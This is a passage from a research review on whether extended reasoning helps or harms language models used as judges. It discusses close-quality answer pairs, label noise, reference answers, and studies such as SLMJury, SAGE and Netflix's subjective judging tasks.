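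1 − (I(A; model) + log 2) / log m

If a question has 1,024 candidate answers and a model has no information about the question, the model must be wrong at least 90% of the time, however long it reasons.

For a pairwise judge, m is 2 and the formula gives a lower limit of zero or less, which rules nothing out. But the underlying argument still applies. If nothing in the judge's knowledge or the two answers favours the right one, the judge can only guess, and it will be right half the time with or without reasoning. If the verdict after reasoning is a fresh guess, many verdicts will be degraded but, as with other noise, there will be no net harm.

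Missing knowledge alone therefore can't produce a true U-shape. Reasoning would have to make the judge less accurate than its own first guess, by leading it to abandon a weak but useful hunch. Zhao and colleagues describe a process that could do this. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer on SimpleQA questions that it got wrong, the wrong answer first appeared 17.2% of the way through the trace, compared with 45.7% at low effort. The model then returned to that answer repeatedly, often inventing details to support it. The judge's mistake about the tuning fork may be another example.

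On present evidence, reasoning helps judges very little on the easiest items, most on items with many steps to check, and little again on items where the judge lacks the facts. It is uncertain whether reasoning makes judges less accurate on that last group. *Reasoning Is Not Free* provides the best evidence that it can, because it found losses on knowledge pairs, but those losses could be chance, and nobody has shown that they occurred on the hardest pairs.

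## Comparisons between answers of similar quality

A judge that lacks the facts it needs can only guess which of two answers is right. A judge that knows everything relevant may also have to guess if the answers are about equally good. The quality gap, which is how much better one answer is than the other, differs from difficulty. When the gap looks small, whether reasoning helps depends on why the answers look alike.

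### Close answers with and without a right choice

Suppose a judge compares two proofs that are identical except for a wrong sign in one of them. A judge scoring clarity would rate them the same, but only one proof is valid if the criterion is correctness. If the judge instead compares two essays that experienced readers like equally, one with a livelier opening and the other with a fuller conclusion, there is no hidden error to find.

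Reasoning can help a great deal with the proofs. A fast verdict is close to a coin flip unless the judge happens to notice the sign error, but a judge that checks each line will find it. If the judge has to choose between the essays, it can only look for a reason to prefer one, and either the opening or the conclusion can provide that reason. As when the judge lacks the relevant facts, replacing one guess with another doesn't reduce accuracy overall. But after reasoning, the judge may no longer recognize that the essays are equally good.

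The quality gap is also separate from the difficulty of the question. A hard question can produce a pair that is easy to judge if one model solves it and the other writes nonsense, while an easy question can produce two excellent answers that nobody can rank. Brocai and Becker (2026) conclude in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that benchmark builders who include questions that all the tested models answer well, or all answer badly, leave the judge with close pairs.

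### Noisy labels

Counting the verdicts that extra reasoning made worse requires a label for which answer is better. For the essays, that label may reflect only one annotator's preference that day. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) argues more generally that human evaluations form a distribution, and that reducing them to one verdict loses information.

Brocai and Becker describe close pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking. Each answer i has a strength θ(i), and the probability that a rater prefers i to j is

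1 / (1 + e^−Δ), where Δ = θ(i) − θ(j)

Raters prefer the stronger answer about 95% of the time when the gap Δ is 3, but only 55% of the time when it is 0.2. If each label comes from a single rater, 45% of the labels on such close pairs favor the weaker answer.

This affects the measurement of harm in a predictable way. Let q be the probability that a label is right and p the probability that the judge picks the better answer, and assume that the two make their mistakes independently. The judge agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

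pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1)

The measured change in the judge's accuracy is therefore the change in its true accuracy p multiplied by 2q − 1. If reasoning lowers true accuracy by 10 points, the benchmark will show a loss of 9 points where q is 95% and only 1 point where q is 55%. Random label noise hides harm and benefit equally on close pairs. It also makes individual cases almost worthless as evidence, because with q at 55% the labels will count 45% of genuine corrections as degradations.

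Labels can make reasoning look harmful if their errors are correlated with the judge's. Suppose annotators and the judge's fast verdicts both favour the longer answer, but reasoning leads the judge to notice an error in it and switch to the other. This better verdict is then scored as a mistake because it disagrees with the label. This is plausible, since *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* lists subtle errors in long answers among the things human annotators miss.

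### Unstable verdicts on close pairs

Brocai and Becker measured how much the stability of verdicts depends on the gap between two texts' human ratings. Six small AI judges compared pairs from 200 school texts, choosing the one students would find easier to understand, and pairs from 200 student essays, choosing the better one. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted how often a judge picked the same text both times.

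All six judges were less consistent on close pairs, on both datasets. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini picked the same text twice for 66% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest gaps and for 96% in the quarter with the largest. This inconsistency did little harm to the overall ranking. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, picked the same text twice on only 22% of the school-text pairs, yet the ranking built from its verdicts correlated with the human one at 0.68. GPT-5.4 nano was consistent on 78% and reached 0.69.

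Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the pairs with the widest gaps had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. For the closest pairs, the correlation was 0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few points. Brocai and Becker conclude that reversals on close pairs are mostly expected noise, while reversals on distant pairs indicate a real fault in the judge. An experimenter looking for harmful overthinking should also separate the two, since a count of degraded verdicts weights them equally. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs still matter for some purposes, such as a leaderboard comparing top models that perform almost equally well.

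*The Coin Flip Judge?* focuses on pairs of answers that are close in quality. Its 29 pairs came from GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and both answers in each pair were meant to be good. The answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Two judges compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, while repeated scores for the same answer typically varied by about 0.6 points. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict for that pair.

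The instability varied widely between pairs. About three in ten pairs got the same verdict in all 50 trials, while for a similar share, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. A steady preference between answers with nearly equal scores may reflect a small real difference or a consistent bias in the judge. The order of the answers varied randomly between trials, so it may have caused some of the reversals.

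The judges could declare a tie, although the paper calls these verdicts forced choices. On one pair, a judge's most common verdict made up only 44% of the trials. With only two options, it would have made up at least half, so the judges must have used the tie at least sometimes. Allowing ties did not make their verdicts stable.

Neither study varied the amount of reasoning, so they show where verdicts are unstable but not whether reasoning makes them less stable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* came closest to testing this, using a second prompt that included step-by-step instructions. That prompt generally made verdicts less consistent, but the comparison covered only ten questions, and the rest of the wording changed too.

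### Removing the explanation

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* varies the judge's written reasoning on pairs of answers that are close in quality and pairs that are far apart. Its test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions, each with two sets of six answers. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In the hard set, all six come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Human annotators needed 7.3 minutes per comparison on a sample of the easy set and 10.4 minutes on the hard one. Both sets use the same questions, so the quality gap changes while the difficulty of the questions stays fixed.

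The main metric is the share of pairs on which a judge's verdict changes when the order of the two answers is reversed. A second metric counts how many verdicts would have to change for all the verdicts on a question to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. Neither metric checks verdicts against a correct answer, so a judge that declared every pair a tie would get a perfect result on both.

The researchers argue that consistency is a good proxy for accuracy because, on the 599 labelled questions, judges with more inconsistent verdicts also made more errors (a rank correlation of 0.89). This correlation compares different judges, so it does not show that a particular judge becomes more accurate when changing the prompt makes it more consistent.

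In an average of the published figures for the 13 judges, removing the explanation raised the share of inconsistent pairs by about two percentage points on both sets, from 14.7% to 16.6% on the easy set and from 41.3% to 43.6% on the hard one. The effect was less uniform on the hard set, where only seven of the 13 judges became less consistent without the explanation, compared with ten on the easy set.

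The individual results only loosely fit the paper's explanation that this split comes from the judges' ability. GPT-4o mini was the second least consistent judge on the hard set, and removing the explanation cut its inconsistent pairs from 50.2% to 41.7%. The only other judges that clearly improved were DeepSeek-V3 (from 46.7% to 34.9%) and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three also improved on the easy set, so the small quality gap between answers can't be the main reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed, but it reasons internally before it writes anything, so removing its explanation does not produce a fast verdict.

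The figures for each category show something that the overall figures hide.

| Category | Judges less consistent without an explanation, easy set (of 13) | Hard set (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 7 | 9 |
| Precise instruction following | 6 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 12 | 4 |
| Safety | 10 | 9 |
| Focus | 7 | 8 |
| All categories | 10 | 7 |

In mathematics, explanations made nearly every judge more consistent when the answers came from different models, but made nine of the 13 less consistent when all the answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The example of the two proofs would suggest the opposite. One possible reason is that Gemini 2.5 Flash often solved the problem all six times. The right verdict would then be a tie, and a judge that quickly compared the final answers would give that verdict in both orders. A judge that had to write an explanation might find differences in presentation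 and choose a winner, perhaps a different one when the order changed.

If so, these pairs are more like the two essays than the two proofs. The consistency metrics cannot confirm this, because they would be just as good if the fast judges were missing real errors and wrongly calling those pairs ties.

Another experiment in the paper supports the idea that judges use different reasons for different pairs. When each judge wrote its criteria once per question and applied them to every pair of answers, inconsistent pairs fell by 16.1%. The researchers call the underlying problem "situational preference", meaning that a judge's standards change depending on which answers it is comparing. In their only test of longer reasoning, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b became slightly more consistent as its reasoning setting went from low to high.

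### Losing a slight preference

A judge may have a weak but useful preference between two close answers, and reasoning can destroy it. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using the probabilities a model assigns to every possible score before it writes one. Most developers keep only the most likely score. Wang and colleagues also calculated the mean, weighting each score by its probability, and compared judges with and without a brief explanation before the score.

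Suppose answer X is slightly better than answer Y. Without reasoning, the judge gives X a 48% chance of scoring 8 and a 52% chance of scoring 7, and gives Y a 38% chance of 8 and a 62% chance of 7. The most likely score is 7 for both answers, so the judge's written scores are tied. But the mean scores are 7.48 for X and 7.38 for Y, so a developer who calculates them from the probabilities will pick X every time.

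Now suppose the judge writes out its reasoning before each score, and the reasoning adds no new information but always settles firmly on one score, with the same probabilities as before. X will get the higher score in 0.48 × 0.62, or about 30%, of runs. Y will get it in 0.52 × 0.38, or about 20%, and the rest will be ties. Counting a tie as half right, the judge's accuracy on this pair falls from 100% to 55%. The mean scores of the two answers haven't changed, but a single reasoning trace gives only one draw from each answer's score distribution. Averaging many traces would recover the original means, but would take many times the compute.

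The judges' probabilities were less spread out after an explanation in every setting for which the researchers report the spread. When GPT-4o chose between two answers on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its verdict was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. An even split between the answers would give 0.5. Narrowing the spread can discard useful information. Without explanations, Llama 3.1 8B's most likely score was the same for both answers in 35% of RewardBench pairs, but the mean of its score distribution still picked the right answer in 69% of those ties. For GPT-4o, 17% of pairs were ties, and the mean was right in 72% of them.

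When the judges gave scores and the researchers used the mean, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each score, leaving out the explanation improved accuracy in 30 of 40 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 8B scoring answers one at a time on RewardBench, it raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3%. When only the most likely score was used, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.2%. A developer who reads only the written score will therefore miss much of the harm from reasoning, because that score leaves out most of the information in the probabilities.

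The result changes when a judge only has to name the better answer. The three small judges were usually more accurate with reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.2% to 68.6% on RewardBench without it. Without reasoning, GPT-4o improved from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench but fell from 87.3% to 85.9% on MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning often helps a small judge compare answers directly more than it hurts by erasing the judge's slight preference.

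These experiments used models from 2024 and brief explanations, so they provide little evidence about judges trained to reason at length. They also did not test answers of similar quality separately. Accuracy on MT-Bench was measured only on the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which all human raters agreed, which probably excluded many of the closest pairs.

They also used all the pairs to measure the squared error between the judge's preference and the average human preference. In direct comparisons, GPT-4o's error was always lowest without an explanation, but Llama 3.1 8B's was lower with one (0.126 against 0.135 on MT-Bench). For GPT-4o at least, reasoning seems to make the judge more decisive than the humans it is supposed to match.

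### Judges that may declare a tie

A judge that can declare a tie can give the correct verdict on the two essays, but reasoning could lead it to pick a winner instead. The most relevant experiment concerns questions with no determinate answer. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) gave seven models 45 items at five lengths of reasoning, from none to unlimited, with five repeats of each. The questions without determinate answers included forecasts of one-off events and open-ended dilemmas, such as how to decide which of two patients with the same clinical profile should get the only ventilator.

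On the indeterminate questions, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 points, with a 95% credible interval from 7.7 to 25.5. There was no such drop on control questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in the more capable mid-sized and large open-weight models and weaker in two frontier systems. In the two weakest models, it was absent or reversed.

Bogdan attributes this to the model's uncertainty about how far to trust its own evidence on these questions. Each further consideration provides information about the question, but also commits the model more firmly to a view of how reliable its evidence is. Bogdan proves that, if this commitment carries a penalty and the uncertainty is large enough, the best policy is to stop after a few strong considerations. The proof depends on penalizing commitment, which an ordinary Bayesian account would not do, so the experiment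 is better evidence than the theorem.

Bogdan assigned the reasoning lengths at random and based the main test on those assignments, because the number of steps a model actually writes depends partly on the model and the question. A secondary analysis based on the number of steps written gave the opposite result. The finding is therefore safest as a claim about the effect of telling a model to reason for longer.

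The analogy with moral dilemmas applies only partly to judges. A judge that must choose A or B cannot report that a pair is indeterminate, so reasoning can't make that verdict less common. The analogy is closer for a judge that may declare a tie, but the dilemma of who gets a ventilator has no settled answer, whereas two essays can in fact be equally good. None of these studies compares fast and reasoned verdicts on pairs for which a tie is known to be correct.

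Judges tend to underuse such options, which makes the risk plausible. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) asked judges whether the evidence on a claim supported it, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. On 150 claims that the dataset labels as having conflicting evidence, four judges still chose a side 21.3% to 48.0% of the time, even though the prompt included an instruction not to and three examples of the right label.

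Xu then asked the judges in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two of them said it did in about two thirds of the cases where they had earlier picked a side. Evidently, a judge can recognise that a case is balanced and still pick a winner. Xu did not vary the amount of reasoning, so it is unknown whether more reasoning would make judges use these labels more or less often.

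Ordinary benchmarks are badly suited to testing whether reasoning makes judges less accurate when two answers are similar in quality. RewardBench labels one answer in every pair as better, and Wang and colleagues gave half a point for a tie. If reasoning replaces a tie with a random choice, the judge will still score half a point on average, so the benchmark will show no loss even if the two answers were equally good and the tie was correct.

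## Tasks with checkable answers and tasks of subjective judgment

A task is verifiable if an accepted procedure can settle whether an answer is correct, such as comparing a number with an answer key or running a program against its tests. It is subjective if the only standard is what people think of the answer, so two careful readers can disagree about which of two good essays is better without either of them being mistaken. Many tasks are a mixture. Anyone can check whether a summary of a news story gets a date wrong, but whether the summary is dull is a matter of opinion.

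The gains on mathematics and code described earlier fit the idea that reasoning helps a judge on verifiable tasks, where there is something to work out, and does little good or even harm on subjective ones. But a large comparison of fast and reasoned verdicts on mathematics found that most judges did better without reasoning. Both results can be right, because the judges in that comparison could see the correct answer.

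### With and without the correct answer in view

In reference-based judging, the judge gets the question, the candidate's answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers are equivalent. *AutoVerifier* (2026) explains that a language model is used for this because reasoning models write long and varied responses, so a program that looks for an exact match will miss correct answers in an unexpected form. A judge can recognise that 0.5, 1/2 and "one half" are the same number. It does not need to solve the problem, and the judging prompt in *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) forbids it to try.

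In reference-free judging, the judge has to solve the problem or check the candidate's steps, which is why reasoning helps so much on mathematics and code in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. A judge that solves the problem in its reasoning trace is in effect writing its own reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tests this directly by having the judge answer the question first and then use its answer as the reference. Judges became much better at spotting wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly, but less accurate on questions they had answered wrongly, because they penalised answers that differed from their own wrong answer.

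A judge can also be given a reference answer for a subjective task. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes two prompts for this. With the first, the judge picks the output that comes closer to the reference in quality and content while still following the original instruction. With the second, the judge considers only which output is more similar to the reference. But a reference essay is one of many possible good essays, so a judge that treats every difference from it as a fault will make mistakes.

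*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested judges that looked for errors in news summaries. The judges' complaints were more precise when they could see the original article, but adding a correct reference summary alongside it removed 82% of that improvement. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

These studies show that being verifiable and having a reference are separate properties of a task, although they did not compare fast and reasoned verdicts. Researchers testing for overthinking have to report both whether a task is verifiable and whether it has a reference.

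### SLMJury

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families. Two student models, one of them also a judge, answered 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks. Three cover mathematics (GSM8K, GSM-Plus and MATH) and two cover science (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge). The other three are multiple-choice tests of what the researchers call general reasoning. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a description. In WinoGrande, it identifies what an ambiguous word refers to, and in TruthfulQA, it answers questions about popular misconceptions.

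Each judge saw the question, the reference and the student's solution, and marked the solution correct or incorrect. To decide whether the judge was right, a program extracted the student's final answer and compared it with the answer key. The judge could write at most 10 tokens for a fast verdict and 8,192 for a reasoned one. Three of the judges always reason and cannot answer within 10 tokens, so the comparison covers the other 13.

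Fast verdicts were more accurate than reasoned ones for 8 of the 13 judges on mathematics, but for the same number of judges, reasoned verdicts were more accurate on general reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on mathematics and raised it by 11.6 points on general reasoning, including a rise from 71.43% to 94.55% on WinoGrande.

In the RewardBench study by Jayarao and colleagues, the same model gained about 19 points from thinking in the Reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code. This seems to contradict the loss on mathematics, but the judges in that comparison had no reference answer. In a separate test, Jayarao and colleagues gave the judges a reference answer written by Claude Sonnet 3.5 but did not let them think.

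| Judge | Fast, no reference | Fast, with reference | Reasoned, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.53% | 50.11% | 70.32% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.79% | 74.41% | 86.92% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.06% | 85.65% | 96.08% |

For the two larger judges, the reference alone gave 40% to 45% of the accuracy gain that thinking gave. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, the share falls to 28% if its accuracy without thinking was the 81.57% that the overlap figures imply. References from an answer key would probably have helped more, since Claude's answers must sometimes have been wrong. The reference did not improve the smallest judge's accuracy, so even comparing an answer with a reference takes some ability.

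The break-even accuracy explains how the reference can reverse the result. Qwen3-4B's reasoned verdicts were about equally accurate in both studies, at 96.1% on RewardBench without a reference and 94.1% on SLMJury's mathematics with one. Its fast verdicts were 77.1% accurate on RewardBench and 96.6% accurate on SLMJury's mathematics. The reference seems to make fast verdicts so accurate that reasoning has few errors left to correct. To produce the loss that Laddha and colleagues measured, reasoning must have changed at least 2.7% of the correct fast verdicts to wrong ones, and more if it also corrected some errors.

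The two studies compared here used different questions and formats, since the RewardBench judges chose between two answers and the SLMJury judges marked one. Jayarao and colleagues published no results for thinking with a reference, and Laddha and colleagues left reference-free judging to future work. The reference is the most plausible explanation for the conflicting results, but it is unproven. An experiment that ran the same judge on the same problems in fast and reasoning modes, with and without the reference, would settle the question.

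### Subject matter or fast accuracy

Laddha and colleagues instead explain their results by arguing that deliberation adds little in mathematics, where answers are verifiable, while general tasks need more thought. They also argue that the cause must be task structure rather than the judge's ability, because deliberation helps the same judge on some tasks and hurts it on others.

However, all eight benchmarks have an answer key, and the judge always receives the reference answer, so comparing mathematics with general reasoning does not compare verifiable tasks with subjective ones. The reference answers include a worked solution in mathematics, but give only the letter of the correct option in science and general reasoning.

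The change of sign is also less common than the two majorities suggest, since only four of the 13 judges did better with fast verdicts on mathematics and with reasoned verdicts on general tasks. Four did better with reasoning in both domains, four did better without it in both (one of them by a trivial margin), and one showed the opposite pattern. Thirteen coin tosses give eight or more heads 29% of the time, so 8 out of 13 is weak evidence for a general rule, even though each judge's results rest on thousands of verdicts.

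Fast accuracy separates the gains from the losses much better. The table below groups the judges by the average accuracy of their fast verdicts in each domain, calculated from each benchmark's published results.

| Domain | Fast accuracy | Judges | Judges that gained from reasoning | Change with reasoning, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Below 90% | 5 | 5 | +2.5 to +29.0 |
| Mathematics | Above 94% | 8 | 0 | −8.5 to −0.5 |
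| Science | Below 76% | 4 | 4 | +8.3 to +32.1 |
| Science | Above 82% | 9 | 5 | −4.5 to +4.4 |
| General | Below 75% | 6 | 6 | +6.6 to +21.8 |
| General | Above 79% | 7 | 2 | −7.9 to +3.0 |

In mathematics, reasoning lowered the accuracy of every judge with a fast accuracy above 94% and raised the accuracy of every judge below 90%. Reasoning also helped every judge with low fast accuracy in the other two domains. A judge's fast accuracy therefore predicts the effect of reasoning better than the subject does, as the break-even formula implies.

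The grouping has a built-in bias. Anything that makes a judge's fast verdicts less accurate, such as an awkward prompt, puts that judge in the lower group and also leaves more errors for reasoning to correct. Qwen3-4B may be an example.

### The WinoGrande result

WinoGrande questions resemble the puzzle in which a trophy does not fit into a suitcase "because it is too big", and the reader has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. The judge could grade a student's answer without solving the puzzle, by checking whether it matched the reference. Yet Laddha and colleagues attribute Qwen3-4B's gain of 23 points to the step-by-step thought that such puzzles require.

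Other judges did this well without reasoning. Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 85.9% on WinoGrande and its 8-billion-parameter model reached 93.8%, so Qwen3-4B's 71.4% without reasoning is peculiar to that judge. Reasoning made Llama-3.1-8B much worse on the same benchmark, lowering its accuracy from 91.6% to 75.5%. The puzzles probably don't require reasoning, since most capable judges didn't need it.

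Another experiment in the study suggests that the wording of the prompt was partly to blame. The researchers added a system prompt that gave the judge a character, such as a strict academic reviewer or a lenient teacher. All six characters raised Qwen3-4B's overall fast accuracy from 87.56% to between 88.35% and 89.74%, above the 87.81% it reached with reasoning. Because strict and lenient characters both helped, the problem with the original fast verdicts was probably superficial. The researchers did not publish these results for each benchmark, so it is unknown whether the improvement came from the WinoGrande verdicts.

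A judge that has the reference answer could still go wrong in two other ways. If the student names the trophy instead of giving a letter, the judge has to look up which letter belongs to the trophy, a small step that reasoning would make easier. The judge may also solve the puzzle itself and trust its own answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. Reasoning could reduce this problem by reminding the judge of its instructions, or worsen it by giving the judge time to argue against the reference. Neither study tested this.

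### Possible errors in the labels

The best judges reach suspiciously similar levels of accuracy. On HellaSwag, Phi-4 reached 79.5% with fast verdicts. Qwen3-14B reached 79.7% with reasoning, and so did both 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 models that always reason. On ARC-Easy, the same four judges scored between 87.3% and 88.0%. A judge that is given the correct letter needs little common sense to compare it with the student's, which casts doubt on Laddha and colleagues' conclusion that HellaSwag is the hardest benchmark because it demands common sense.

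A more likely reason is that the program mislabels many of the students' answers. It has to find the student's chosen option in free text, and when its more reliable rules fail, it uses less reliable ones, such as taking the last letter from A to D in the response. If it picks the wrong letter, a right answer gets the label "incorrect", and a judge that accepts it is marked wrong. This would fit the researchers' error analysis, in which 60–65% of the mistakes by the three best fast judges came from accepting answers labelled as wrong. Laddha and colleagues report how often the program found an answer but not how often that answer was the one the student chose, though they acknowledge that the program may misclassify a small fraction of problems.

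If the labels limit how high accuracy can go, judges whose fast verdicts were 86% accurate on general tasks were already close to the highest possible score, which would explain why reasoning helped them so little. The claim that reasoning is more accurate than fast verdicts on general tasks would then apply mostly to judges whose fast verdicts were failing at a simple comparison.

### Where the losses on mathematics come from

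Most of the harm to the best judges occurred on GSM-Plus, a benchmark whose creators altered school problems from GSM8K, for example by changing the numbers or turning them into fractions. Phi-4 lost 6.7 points on GSM-Plus by reasoning, but only 0.9 on GSM8K and 0.2 on MATH. GSM-Plus also supplies a third of the study's verdicts, so it accounts for more than nine tenths of the overall loss for each of the three best fast judges, Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. For these judges, the evidence that reasoning harms mathematical judging therefore comes largely from altered school problems.

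Qwen2.5-3B lost the most accuracy of any judge when it reasoned, falling from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus and from 91.3% to 79.5% on MATH. The researchers report that its errors cluster on solutions with partly correct steps and a wrong final answer. In their explanation, the reasoning judge follows the student's argument, finds the steps plausible and accepts the result. A judge limited to ten tokens cannot follow the argument, so it only compares the student's final answer with the reference answer. This mechanism is believable and is a concrete example of irrelevant considerations entering a verdict, but the researchers give no counts and describe it only for this judge. A judge that re-solves the problem could also be marked wrong for disagreeing with an incorrect reference answer.

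Some simpler explanations can be ruled out. Both prompts include the instruction to look only at the final answer and ignore the student's steps, so that instruction gave the fast judges no advantage. The prompts differ in whether they ask for one word or for an explanation followed by a verdict. The Qwen3 judges also switched to thinking mode and a higher temperature for their reasoned verdicts, but five of the other judges, which all stayed at temperature zero, lost accuracy on mathematics too. Unreadable verdicts were too rare among the better judges to matter.

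The study tested only two token budgets, so it cannot show whether the harm begins with the first sentence of explanation or only after a thousand tokens. Laddha and colleagues suggest testing budgets of 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens to find out.

### Subjective verdicts at Netflix

The most direct evidence on subjective tasks comes from *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (Dong, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which used four yes-or-no tasks from Netflix's recommendation service. Two sensitivity tasks cover whether a user's query breaks the guidelines on sensitive content and whether a generated response complies with them. Two quality tasks cover whether a response's text addresses the query and whether the catalogue title it recommends does. Human annotators supplied the correct verdicts by applying the company's written guidelines.

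The measure is macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for "yes" and "no" verdicts. Each F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. For "yes", precision is the share of the judge's "yes" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of true "yes" cases that the judge finds. Because macro-F1 averages the two scores, a judge cannot score well by always giving the more common verdict. The researchers tested a leading general-purpose model and a leading reasoning model but did not name them.

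| Judge | Query sensitivity | Response sensitivity | Response sensitivity, majority of 8 verdicts | Text quality | Title quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, no reasoning | 0.901 | 0.622 | 0.690 | 0.892 | 0.513 |
| General model, explanation first | 0.893 | 0.605 | 0.593 | 0.884 | 0.517 |
| General model, structured reasoning | 0.887 | 0.619 | 0.574 | 0.876 | 0.520 |
| Reasoning model, low effort | 0.895 | 0.564 | 0.615 | 0.882 | 0.503 |
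| Reasoning model, high effort | 0.874 | 0.580 | 0.623 | 0.863 | 0.502 |

The general model's score on query sensitivity fell from 0.901 without reasoning to 0.887 with it. The reasoning model at high effort scored 0.874. Reasoning helped the general model only on title quality, where its score rose from 0.513 to 0.520.

These differences are small. Each score is an average of five runs with a standard deviation below 0.01, so run-to-run variation gives the difference between two scores a standard error of at most about 0.006. The fall of 0.014 on query sensitivity is more than twice that. The rise of 0.007 on title quality is about the same size as the standard error, so it may be due to chance. Dong and colleagues do not report how many items each test set contains, so all the figures have additional uncertainty of unknown size.

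The reasoning model is a different model, so its lower scores could reflect its training. Comparing its two effort settings avoids this problem. High effort lowered its score by about 0.02 on query sensitivity and text quality, the two tasks it did well. Of the two tasks it did badly, high effort raised its score by 0.016 on response sensitivity and made no difference on title quality.

If reasoning only added random errors, a majority vote over eight verdicts should remove many of them. Without reasoning, voting raised the general model's score on response sensitivity from 0.622 to 0.690. With structured reasoning, voting lowered it from 0.619 to 0.574. The reasoning traces must have pushed many verdicts in the same wrong direction. But voting helped the dedicated reasoning model, so the problem is with the general model's traces and not with reasoning about sensitivity in general.

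Two open-weight judges gave a different result. Mistral-7B scored higher with reasoning on all four tasks, with its largest gain on response sensitivity (from 0.555 to 0.646). Qwen2.5-7B gained on query sensitivity (from 0.748 to 0.805) and text quality but lost on the other two. Dong and colleagues suggest that models with strong mathematical training take an analytical approach to questions that need a more human one, and that Mistral does not. Comparing two models that differ in many ways cannot establish that. The results again partly track how well each judge scored without reasoning. On query sensitivity and text quality, the general model scored about 0.9 without reasoning and lower with it, while both open-weight judges started much lower and improved. Response sensitivity does not fit this pattern, because Qwen2.5-7B started at 0.561 and still lost 0.041.

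The researchers then trained the open-weight judges by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each correct verdict. Qwen2.5-7B soon learned to reason less. On query sensitivity, its average response shrank from about 300 tokens to about 170, and its score fell from 0.805 to 0.749, almost exactly what it had scored without reasoning. The researchers tried to prevent this with a bonus for length, but only on correct verdicts:

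reward = 1 + λL if the verdict is correct and the response length L is below a target, and otherwise 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one

With a target of 1,000 tokens and λ = 0.0002, the bonus is worth at most 0.2. The judge's responses grew to about 980 tokens and its score rose to 0.851. Another reward encouraged the same length whether or not the verdict was correct. It produced responses of about 990 tokens but a score of only 0.760, and the researchers describe the extra text as filler. Long reasoning can therefore help on a subjective task if training rewards it only when the verdict is correct. The study does not include a judge trained equally well to answer fast, so it cannot show that reasoning is better.

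Dong and colleagues also had the general model impersonate 1,500 characters. On one of the sensitivity tasks, macro-F1 ranged from 0.416 for the worst character to 0.792 for the best. They take this as evidence that much of the error in subjective judging comes from the wrong style of reasoning. But each character gave its own verdict as well as its own reasons. A judge playing someone who finds nothing offensive will disagree with the annotators however it reasons.

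### Agreement with people and with other models

Subjective tasks have no answer key, so researchers measure a judge by its agreement with someone else's scores. The choice of scorer can affect whether reasoning appears to help.

Laddha and colleagues ran two such tests. In SummEval, the judges scored 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and the researchers compared the scores with those of human experts. In MT-Bench, the judges gave one overall score to each of 80 two-turn conversations, and the researchers compared these scores with those of two much larger models. Both comparisons used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

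| Judge | SummEval, against human scores | MT-Bench, against model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.520 | 0.215 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.479 | 0.570 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 0.489 | 0.500 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.375 | 0.073 |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning | 0.325 | 0.372 |

Compared with their ordinary counterparts, all three reasoning models agreed far more with the larger models and slightly less with the human experts. Laddha and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds useful information when a judge scores quality but adds noise when it marks answers right or wrong. The SummEval column does not support this conclusion, because scoring summaries is also a judgment of quality.

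The gain on MT-Bench may reflect preferences shared by models that reason at length, rather than better judgment. The benchmarks' content may also matter, because MT-Bench includes coding, mathematics and logic questions, on which a reasoning judge can find real errors. On SummEval, Phi-4-Reasoning did worse than Phi-4 even on consistency with the article (0.486 against 0.555), the most checkable of the four qualities, and was slightly ahead only on relevance.

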